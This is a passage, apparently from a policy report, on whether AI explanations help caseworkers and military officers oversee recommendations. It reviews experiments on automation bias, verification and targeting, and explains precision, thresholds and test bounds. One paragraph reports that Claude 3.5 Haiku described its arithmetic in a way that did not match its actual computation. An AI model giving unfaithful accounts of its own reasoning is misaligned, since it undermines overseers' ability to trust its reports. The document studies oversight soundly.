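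Agreeing with a model more often helps only when the model is right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without reasons, did better than people alone, but that adding reasons did not improve quality further. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the 2026 version of the study concludes that bare recommendations improved decisions and that recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led people to follow more of the model's rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives", which here means good proposals that people wrongly turned down. They also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, where a person correctly rejects bad advice. Wright gives no figure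 for either effect.

The benchmark for "good" was also a matter of opinion. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that four experts judged the submissions. Four other experts might have judged some of them differently, particularly on the subjective criteria, where the reasons had the most influence.

Wright and Okoone describe all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but 156 were students or recent graduates. The other 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The discrepancy matters less because the effects were similar in both groups, and expertise in the subject apparently gave no protection.

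One finding is more favourable to explanations. When the model recommended rejecting a submission on factual grounds, people were more likely to overrule it the more they clicked around the submission, especially if they had seen the model's reasons. Perhaps the reasons gave them something specific to check. But the study did not control how much people clicked, and those who already doubted the model may have looked harder for evidence against it.

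*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 320 online participants who received predictions from a later model, GPT-4o. Written explanations increased participants' reliance on the model, including when it was wrong, without making them more accurate.

### From innovation screening to benefits and targeting

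In benefit fraud detection, the equivalent of wrongly rejecting a proposal is wrongly investigating an applicant. In both cases, a person has accepted a model's argument against someone. Okoone reports that the researchers think written reasons could usefully support "conservative" decisions in fraud detection. That may be true from the agency's point of view, but an extra investigation is not the cautious option for an innocent claimant.

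The effect would probably differ in size for caseworkers. Much of their job is comparing claims with records, which is closer to judging the factual criteria, where reasons made little difference. The risk is greater when a caseworker has to decide whether an applicant's account of their living arrangements is credible. Caseworkers also use the same tool for months and may learn its weaknesses, while the participants had a single session of 60 to 90 minutes. But a caseworker with a backlog may have no more time per file than the participants had.

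Targeting differs even more from the experiment. The question of whether a vehicle is a launcher has a true answer, and an analyst can often request another image, but deciding whether a man carrying something near a road is a fighter depends much more on judgement. A fluent paragraph about his "pattern of movement" could be as persuasive as the reasons in the experiment. Soldiers have training and a chain of command, which the participants lacked, but the study does not show whether these would help. Its results give military testers a good reason to compare operators' decisions with and without written reasons, but they do not replace that comparison.

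### Sources and internal measurements

An operator usually needs to know whether a claim is true, and she doesn't need the model's real reasons to find out. If the model writes that an applicant changed address in March and links to the form, the caseworker can check the form, whether or not the model used it. An analyst could likewise follow a link to the original image, with its time and sensor, and judge the shape for himself.

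Links to sources help only if they support the claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked four early products. Citations fully supported about half of the generated sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Current products may do much better, but an agency should repeat the check on a sample of its own files before relying on them. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a US Air Force officer's study of language models in military planning, calls for research into an "Attribution Traceability Score", which suggests that commanders don't yet have a standard measure to ask for.

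Checking a model's citations also doesn't reveal what the model left out. It can cite three documents that support a flag and omit a letter that resolves the concern. An operator who never opens the links may still be more confident because they are there. A source can also establish that an applicant moved house, but not that moving house is a good reason to investigate her. For single facts, though, citations are the most useful thing a language model can offer an operator today.

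The other alternative is to measure what happens inside the model. As the model processes a file, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether, for example, an applicant is foreign. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains that information, but the model may not have used it. To test whether it did, researchers alter the representation and see whether the answer changes.

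Such methods can expose a false account directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one. Perry's description of language models' reasoning as "untraceable" is therefore too strong, but tracing it is slow. The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of work.

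The work also requires access to the model's internals. A tester with that access could investigate a suspected dependence on nationality before deployment, but a caseworker or targeting officer can't do this during a shift. At most, they might get an automatic warning from a probe, and the agency would have to measure how often the probe misses problems and raises false alarms before anyone relied on it.

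## What people do with explanations: experiments with civilians and soldiers

An explanation may be faithful and easy to read without improving an operator's decisions. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which people make decisions with and without explanations. In many studies, people who had both a recommendation and an explanation did better than people who had no help, but the recommendation alone could have produced that improvement. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers have to give another group the same recommendation without the explanation.

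Even this comparison can mislead when the machine is much more accurate than the person. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With the AI's help they reached 74.6 percent, but the AI alone reached 87.0 percent, so removing the people would have raised accuracy further. In a task like this, anything that makes people agree with the machine more often will raise their score, including an explanation they don't understand.

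A more informative test pairs a person with a machine that is about equally accurate but makes different mistakes. Accepting every answer from the machine then doesn't improve accuracy, and the pair can do better only if the person spots the machine's errors. Researchers call it complementary performance when the pair does better than either would alone.

### Equally accurate partners

Bansal and colleagues ran such a test with 1,626 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In two of the tasks, people judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beer in one task and books in the other, was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, people answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions of the kind used in American law school admissions. The researchers chose the items so that the AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions right. In pilot studies, people working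 alone scored 87 percent on the beer reviews, 85 percent on the book reviews and 67 percent on the logic questions.

About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some had no help, and others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. For the reviews, the researchers had recalibrated these scores because the model's own were unreliable. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME, either for the recommended answer only or for both answers. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations because no automated method gave sensible ones. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90 percent, which nobody could reach just by following the AI.

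The AI's recommendation and confidence score helped people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, people who had both were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people working alone in the main study and 84 percent for the AI. Adding the AI's highlighted words gave 88 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In none of the three tasks did any kind of explanation significantly improve on the confidence score, even when a person had prepared it. On beer reviews, however, 70 percent of those who saw the prepared explanations rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence score.

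These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. For example, a beer review might open with a sentence of praise and end in disappointment. If the software highlights the first sentence, a reader can easily stop there and agree that the review is positive.

For book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less. Consistent with this explanation, participants who judged books were the most likely to report ignoring the AI.

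The researchers also tried to make the explanations more cautious by having the software highlight the best evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. The second set of highlighted words may have raised doubts without helping people find the right answer.

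An agency that is considering paying for explanations should want to know what they add to a confidence score, because many models can produce such a score with little extra work. Explanations might have looked better against a recommendation alone, which is a less demanding comparison.

### Relying too much and relying on the wrong things

The results for right and wrong advice point to two separate problems. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish between following a machine too often and following it in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she adopts the machine's answer when it differs from her own:

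γ = Pr(final answer = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ her own answer)

Suppose an analyst and a detector disagree about 20 images. The detector is right about 12 of them and the analyst about the other 8. A judge who could always tell from the images which of the two was right would follow the detector 12 times, a reliance level of 60 percent, and get all 20 right. Someone who always followed the detector would get 12 right.

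The detector is right about 12 of the 20 images. One analyst also follows it 12 times, but she picks badly, and it is right in only 8 of those cases. She is right about 4 of the 8 images on which she keeps her own answer, so her total is 12, no better than the detector alone. Her colleague follows the detector 16 times, which is too often, but those include all 12 cases where it is right. He is also right about the 4 images on which he overrules it, so his total is 16.

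Guo and colleagues measure both kinds of loss against the most that judgement could add. Let R be the perfect judge's score, Rᵐ the best score possible at the person's own reliance level, B the person's actual score, and Δ the gap between R and the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
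|---|---|---|
| Times she or he follows the detector | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Best score possible at that level (Rᵐ) | 20 | 16 |
| Actual score (B) | 12 | 16 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 1 | 0 |

An explanation can make people rely on an AI more without making them better at telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice. The beer and logic results seem to fit this pattern. If people had been following the AI too rarely, relying on it more might even have raised their scores, but an agency could get the same benefit by telling staff to follow the system more often.

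Guo and colleagues add that an ideal judge could already get everything in an explanation from the case and the recommendation, so the explanation would never change the judge's decision. Real operators are tired, hurried or inexperienced, and an explanation can help them by pointing out something they would have missed. On this view, an explanation's value depends on how much work it saves the reader.

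### What the pooled studies show

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate experiments. All the studies had participants classify things correctly or incorrectly, and all assigned different people to different conditions. To put the results on one scale, Haag divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

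effect = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

He first compared explained recommendations with no help, across about 4,589 participants. The effect was 0.52 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). He then compared explained recommendations with AI support without explanations, across 7,706 participants, and the effect was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, these effects are gains of about five points and one point. Most of the benefit in the first comparison therefore comes from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

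Even the one-point gain may be an overestimate. Haag and an assistant rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. In the second comparison, studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects.

| Studies comparing explained with unexplained AI support | Effect |
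|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 |

The effect is not statistically significant in the low-risk studies, and it narrowly misses significance when the high-risk studies are excluded. It did not differ significantly by type of explanation either: it was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for explanations by similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These results give an agency little basis for choosing between SHAP and counterfactuals for its caseworkers.

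Haag found some variation between studies, but most of it came from five unusual results. Without them, the effect was 0.10 and the studies agreed fairly well, so the small average is unlikely to come from large successes and large failures cancelling out. Effects could still cancel out within a study, because Haag measured overall accuracy. If explanations helped people when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong, the study could show no effect.

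The meta-analysis has other limits. Only some of its "AI alone" groups saw a confidence score. It also leaves out experiments that gave explanations after a task as lessons for the next one, a use closer to that of the after-action reviews in DARPA's programme.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that adding a human reviewer makes an accurate system more accurate, though it may have other good reasons to keep a person in charge of a decision, such as accountability or a claimant's right to be heard.

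### Explanations that people can check

If explanations help mainly by saving work, they should help more when the machine's answer is hard to check without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze, and the researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong.

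In their theory, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. They can solve the problem themselves, verify the answer or simply accept it, which takes no effort. A caseworker might need 20 minutes to review a file from scratch. An explanation that lists "housing situation" and "assets" as the main reasons for a flag still leaves her with most of that work, so on a busy day she may accept the flag. If the explanation instead points to two forms that give different addresses for the same month, she can check it in two minutes and probably will.

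The maze results fit the theory. In the first experiment, when the mazes were easy, explanations made no difference to overreliance, as in many earlier studies. As the mazes became harder, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. In the second and third experiments, explanations that took less effort to follow reduced overreliance more. In the fourth, with 114 people, paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

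The fifth experiment used money to measure how much 76 people valued the explanations. They put a higher price on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes. People who accept a wrong answer may therefore be making a fairly sensible choice about effort, not just showing a fixed bias.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to force people to think, for example by making them wait before the AI's explanation appeared. As a result, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. They did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

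Fok and Weld (2023) generalise the point about effort in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the recommendation. They model this on a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. The time needed to find a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

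A maze works the same way. If the AI draws a way out, a person can trace the route with a finger. She accepts it if it reaches the exit and solves the maze herself if it runs through a wall. An AI that was right only 60 times in 100 would still save her from solving 60 mazes, and she would lose little time on its 40 mistakes. Complementary performance is therefore possible even when the AI is less accurate than the person.

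To support the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and sort them by whether the explanation allowed verification.

| Explanation allows verification | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all five |
| No | 21 | In none |
| No | 3 | Yes, but recommendations and confidence scores also achieved it without explanations |

Most of the 21 failures involve feature attribution, on subjects such as loans, reoffending and medical treatment. One concerns fraud detection, where a list of the inputs that pushed up a score doesn't show whether there was any fraud. The five successes include the maze and several kinds of question answering, where an explanation can quote a passage that contains the answer.

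The sorting is only suggestive. Fok and Weld used their own judgment, after the results were published, to decide which explanations allowed verification, and they had only five successes to sort. The maze experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers varied the effort of checking and overreliance changed with it. But mazes are unusual problems, as Fok and Weld acknowledge, and most decisions that agencies care about are harder to verify than a maze, though not purely matters of opinion.

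Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to decisions about single cases. That fits the argument for giving caseworkers links to sources, which they can check whether or not the model used them. But a tester still needs a faithful explanation to predict what the model will do next month.

People can also usually verify that something is present, but not that it is absent. A path through a maze proves that there is a way out, but a path that hits a wall does not prove that there is none. Similarly, an analyst can zoom in on a launch tube to confirm that it is there, but has nothing comparable to look at when the system reports that there are no civilians nearby.

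### Cadets, the public and an aircraft test

The civilian experiments mostly used people with no training for the task and little to lose. Soldiers differ in both respects and belong to an organisation that teaches them when to follow instructions. Few experiments have studied them.

Horowitz and Kahn first ran the aircraft identification experiment in 2022, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and urban areas of China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 45 percent of the 529 they invited. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

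Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described its source as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. The experiment shows how soldiers treat advice, but it doesn't show what an explanation would add, because nobody received one.

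The five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, give the most useful figures. The researchers estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, and the estimates come from a model that adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

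Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers from one country, answered three years later than the public and were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public. They were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are nearly guessing lose little accuracy by taking advice. The model's adjustment for practice scores should correct for some of this difference, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

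People's knowledge of AI also seems to matter. In the 9,000-person experiment, automation bias followed a pattern that Horowitz and Kahn compare to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and took a more sober view of it. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points, whereas among the young public those who agreed were ahead by 26.6 points.

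The figures on algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 percent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But only about half of the advice was correct, so if these are percentages of all trials, people rejected correct advice roughly nine times in ten.

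The likelier explanation is that the analysis includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's advice. They had no reason to switch, but the researchers coded anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as having rejected it. The 702 members of the public made 3,510 decisions in the easier rounds, and about 45 percent of the rounds came with AI advice. That gives about 1,580 decisions with advice, and the researchers analysed 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519, and the researchers analysed 516. They therefore seem to have analysed all the decisions made with advice, without removing those where the person already agreed. If so, the figures count a lot of agreement as aversion and don't show how often either group turned down good advice.

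Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a person made no significant difference. Young members of the public hardly reacted to either description. Kahn and colleagues see these results as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence.

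However, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice separately. The cadets couldn't have known this, and it was reasonable of them to give weight to testing, but they had only a sentence about testing to go on and no results. If soldiers in the field react to such claims as the cadets did, an inflated claim by a vendor or a programme office could lead them into automation bias.

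### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) examines decisions closer to those that worry critics of military AI. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of a targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes.

Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they call the gap algorithmic aversion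 and conclude that "explainable AI" features reduce it and encourage more thoughtful evaluation.

If the finding about explanations is sound, it is the best evidence so far that they influence soldiers. But it is unclear from the abstract whether the researchers assigned explanations at random within one experiment, which would let them attribute any difference in approval to the explanations. A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes both experiments as comparisons of AI with human analysts, and says that only the second included explanatory data. If that is right, the claim rests on comparing two separate experiments, whose participants or scenarios may also have differed. The finding that people preferred human sources does not have this weakness, provided that the researchers assigned the source at random within each experiment.

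According to the same reader, the explanation consisted of three items of source data, which would make it quite different from a SHAP chart or a saliency map. An officer who sees that a recommendation is based on, say, an intercepted call and two sightings can weigh that evidence and perhaps check it. The result would then support the argument about verification more than the argument for explaining how a model calculates.

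More approval also may not mean better decisions. Suppose officers approve 60 percent of the strikes that people propose and 50 percent of those that the AI proposes. The gap would close if explanations raised approval of the AI's strikes to 60 percent, but also if more detail lowered approval of the human-proposed strikes to 50 percent. These two outcomes would affect civilians near the targets very differently. If some of the proposed strikes were unlawful, an explanation that made officers more comfortable with all of them would do harm while appearing to correct a bias.

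A preference for human sources should be called algorithm aversion only if the machine is at least as reliable as the officers, and approval rates don't measure reliability. Officers who approve fewer of the machine's strikes than of their colleagues' may still be approving too many of both. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limitations.

People in this study tended not to defer to the machine when they could have. This counts against what legal and ethical writers often assume, that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system proposes. As Shereshevsky points out, those writers have seldom had evidence for this assumption.

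The Australian Army Research Centre reports a third pattern, from realistic simulations in which participants had to make moral decisions about using lethal force. Its researchers recorded what participants did as well as what they said, and found that input from the AI made no detectable difference to their choices. They suggest that people may not always take a system's data into account, a possibility that most work in the field ignores. Operators who pay no attention to the system are neither biased towards it nor averse to it, and an explanation is unlikely to influence them. However, failing to detect a difference is only weak evidence that there is none, since a modest effect is easy to miss in a small or varied group.

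### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once the designs are side by side, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | How often the advice was right | Did each case have a known answer? | What the researchers measured | Did they test explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 84% of reviews, 65% of logic questions | Yes | Accuracy | Yes, with random assignment |
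| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Some answers deliberately wrong | Yes | Acceptance of wrong answers | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | About half the time | Yes, and visible in the easier rounds | Changes of answer | No |
| *Black Box Warfare* | No accuracy reported | Not in the published summaries | Approval of strikes | Yes, but perhaps across two experiments |

The accuracy of the advice affects what people learn to expect. When an adviser is wrong half the time, as in the aircraft test, people have good reason to be wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst using a detector that is right 95 times in 100 would learn to accept its output, and the five errors would come after long runs of correct results. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore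 underestimate automation bias in daily use. People judging the reviews and logic questions also got immediate feedback, which a targeting officer may lack.

How people respond to higher stakes may depend on whether they can check the answer they are given. In the maze experiments, people could check answers against the maze, and those who stood to earn more accepted fewer wrong ones. An officer who sees only a machine's recommendation to strike has little to check, so he can be careful only by refusing. This could explain why the Israeli participants were most reluctant when collateral damage was high, and why more information removed the difference between human and machine sources. No experiment has yet tested that explanation directly.

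Time pressure discourages checking. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 in a day. An officer who had to review all 50 in a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each, including the time to read any explanation. The maze experiments suggest that if verifying a target takes half an hour, the officer will start accepting recommendations without checking them, however good the explanations are. An experiment whose interface had no queue of further targets would not show this effect.

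Refusing a strike also has different consequences in a survey than in a real operation. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project page for what appears to be the same Israeli research, describes an experimental survey of military personnel. An officer who rejects a strike in a survey loses nothing, but in a war he may have to explain to a commander why a launcher survived to fire. The participants also knew researchers were studying them, and some may have given the answer that looked responsible.

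Reports from Gaza suggest less caution than the survey does. *Black Box Warfare* itself, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, refers to reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 people as targets in the early weeks of the war. According to those reports, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators may have been following policy, in which case an experiment on individual judgement would not have predicted their behaviour and better explanations would not have changed it much.

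What a study can establish depends most on whether its task has a right answer. A beer review is positive or negative, and an aircraft in the test was friendly or hostile, so researchers could count separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice. Approving a strike that will kill bystanders depends on a judgement about proportionality, and trained lawyers may disagree about it. The experiment with GPT-4's written reasons had a similar problem, because its benchmark was a panel's opinion. In such cases researchers can still record whether people accept more or less advice, but they can't call the change an improvement without some independent standard.

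Military researchers could get around part of this problem by using cases with known facts, such as old images of vehicles that later evidence identified. They could mix wrong recommendations with right ones and assign explanations at random. The West Point study scored correctness but did not test explanations. *Black Box Warfare* tested explanations, but Shereshevsky's account of it gives approval rates and not errors. Until a study with soldiers both tests explanations and scores correctness, the evidence that explanations help soldiers reject a bad target has to come from experiments that use mazes and quiz questions.

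## How performance is measured and what the figures show

Testers measure how often a system is right by comparing its outputs with the correct answers and counting the errors. They can turn the same counts into several percentages, some of which make the system look much better than others, and a vendor who quotes only one may not say which it is.

### One set of results, several scores

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, of which 100 are real targets, such as missile launchers. It flags 90 of the targets and 5 percent of the other 9,900 objects.

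| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 flagged objects that are not targets are false positives, or false alarms. The 10 unflagged targets are false negatives, or misses. Testers calculate the usual scores from these counts.

| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
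| Accuracy | Share of all objects the detector got right | (90 + 9,405) / 10,000 | 95% |
| Recall | Share of real targets it flagged | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False negative rate | Share of real targets it missed | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-targets it flagged | 495 / 9,900 | 5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that were real targets | 90 / 585 | 15% |

Only about 15 of every 100 flags are right, though an analyst who hears that the detector is 95 percent accurate may well expect 95 to be. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate, because it would be right about all 9,900 non-targets, but it would find no launchers.

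Precision is low because targets are rare. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when it applies to 9,900 objects. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of objects that really are targets, then

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

At a base rate of 1 percent, the detector's precision is 15 percent. If testers used images in which half the objects were targets, its precision would be 95 percent with the same error rates. In a quiet region with 10 targets among 10,000 objects, it would be below 2 percent. Precision measured in a test is therefore a poor guide to precision in the field unless the base rates are similar.

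If 1 percent of benefit claims were fraudulent and a model had these error rates, about 85 of every 100 claimants it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

### Whether a score is a probability

A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance that the object is a target only if the detector is well calibrated. To check, testers collect the objects that scored about 0.8 and count how many were targets. If only half were, the detector is overconfident at that level. Engineers plot this comparison across all scores in a reliability diagram. They can often correct a poorly calibrated model without retraining it, by fitting a curve that converts its raw scores into observed frequencies.

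A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. A program that gave every object in the example a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, since 1 percent of the objects are targets, but it would not help an analyst choose which to examine. Engineers also have to repeat the correction when the mix of cases changes, for the same reason that Smart Check's training examples tended to make its scores too high.

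### Choosing the threshold

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The table compares invented results for the same detector at three thresholds with those for the program that never flags anything.

| Threshold | Targets found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 5% | 80.2% |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| High | 60 | 99 | 38% | 98.6% |
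| Never flags | 0 | 0 | – | 99.0% |

It is better to choose a threshold by deciding how bad each kind of error is, because choosing by accuracy would mean switching the detector off. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the high threshold is the best of the three. Its 40 misses and 99 false alarms are as bad as 499 false alarms, compared with 595 for the middle threshold. If a miss is fifty times as bad, the middle threshold is better than the high one, with a total equivalent to 995 false alarms rather than 2,099.

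For a calibrated score there is a simple rule, which Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply to alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. If an alert has probability p of being a real attack, closing it costs p × C_FN on average, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Investigating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Investigating is the cheaper choice when p is at least

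t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t* is 1/11, or about 0.09, so analysts should investigate even an alert that is 90 percent likely to be harmless. A threshold of 0.5, a common default, is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

In simulations on a public set of network traffic, Chowdhury and Tanvir found that the rule greatly reduced the total cost of errors, while showing analysts uncorrected scores led to more missed attacks. But no analysts took part, and the extra misses largely follow from the researchers' assumption that people who saw uncorrected scores would act only on those of 0.7 or more. The rule is arithmetically sound and does not depend on the simulation.

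The difficulty is in deciding how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly attacking a civilian is ten times as bad as missing a fighter, the threshold for an attack rises to 0.91. If a flag only prompts an analyst to open another image, a false alarm wastes a minute or two and a much lower threshold makes sense. A threshold that is right for a search can therefore be indefensible for a strike. An engineer can calculate t* once someone has decided how bad each error is, but data cannot show how many missed launchers are as bad as one bombed bus. That is a policy decision, and so is the number of innocent claimants a city is willing to investigate for each fraud it finds.

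CSET recommends that commanders prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and the tolerance for risk change. Commanders therefore need to know that the threshold exists and how each setting affects both kinds of error. Otherwise, an engineer or a vendor in effect chooses the setting for them.

### What a test sample can prove

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask which failure rate would be high enough to make such a clean result unlikely, with a chance of only 5 percent:

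(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 30 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still nearly 10 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure, or about 475 if one failure occurs. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

A test also needs enough trials of the relevant kind. The test of 10,000 objects includes only 100 targets, so even if the detector had found every one, its true miss rate could be as high as 3 percent. Measuring how often the detector mistakes ambulances for launchers requires about 300 ambulances, however many trees and houses the images contain.

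Independent trials are hard to obtain. Three hundred frames of one parked truck are hardly more informative than one, because whatever makes the detector succeed or fail on the first frame will probably affect the rest in the same way. Updating the model also weakens earlier results, because those trials tested different software. War on the Rocks, an online journal on military affairs, points out that the large general-purpose AI models the Pentagon now uses change every few months. A careful test of one version may therefore be barely finished before the next is released.

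### When conditions change

The 3/n bound assumes that the test cases come from the same conditions as actual use. Three hundred failure-free trials in a desert do not bound the failure rate in snow. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it later receives.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, gives examples of how models' performance varied with conditions in her book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, success rates fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review does not explain how the testers defined success, but a fall that large would matter under any definition. The models also struggled with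 Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

Even a change in the weather can make a detector perform worse. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. Soldiers told her that an algorithm had performed worse as the weather shifted, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. Soldiers can't count on noticing every such problem, because a missed launcher, unlike a false alarm, doesn't appear on the screen. A new camera or a higher flying altitude can have similar effects, because the detector then receives images unlike those it was trained on.

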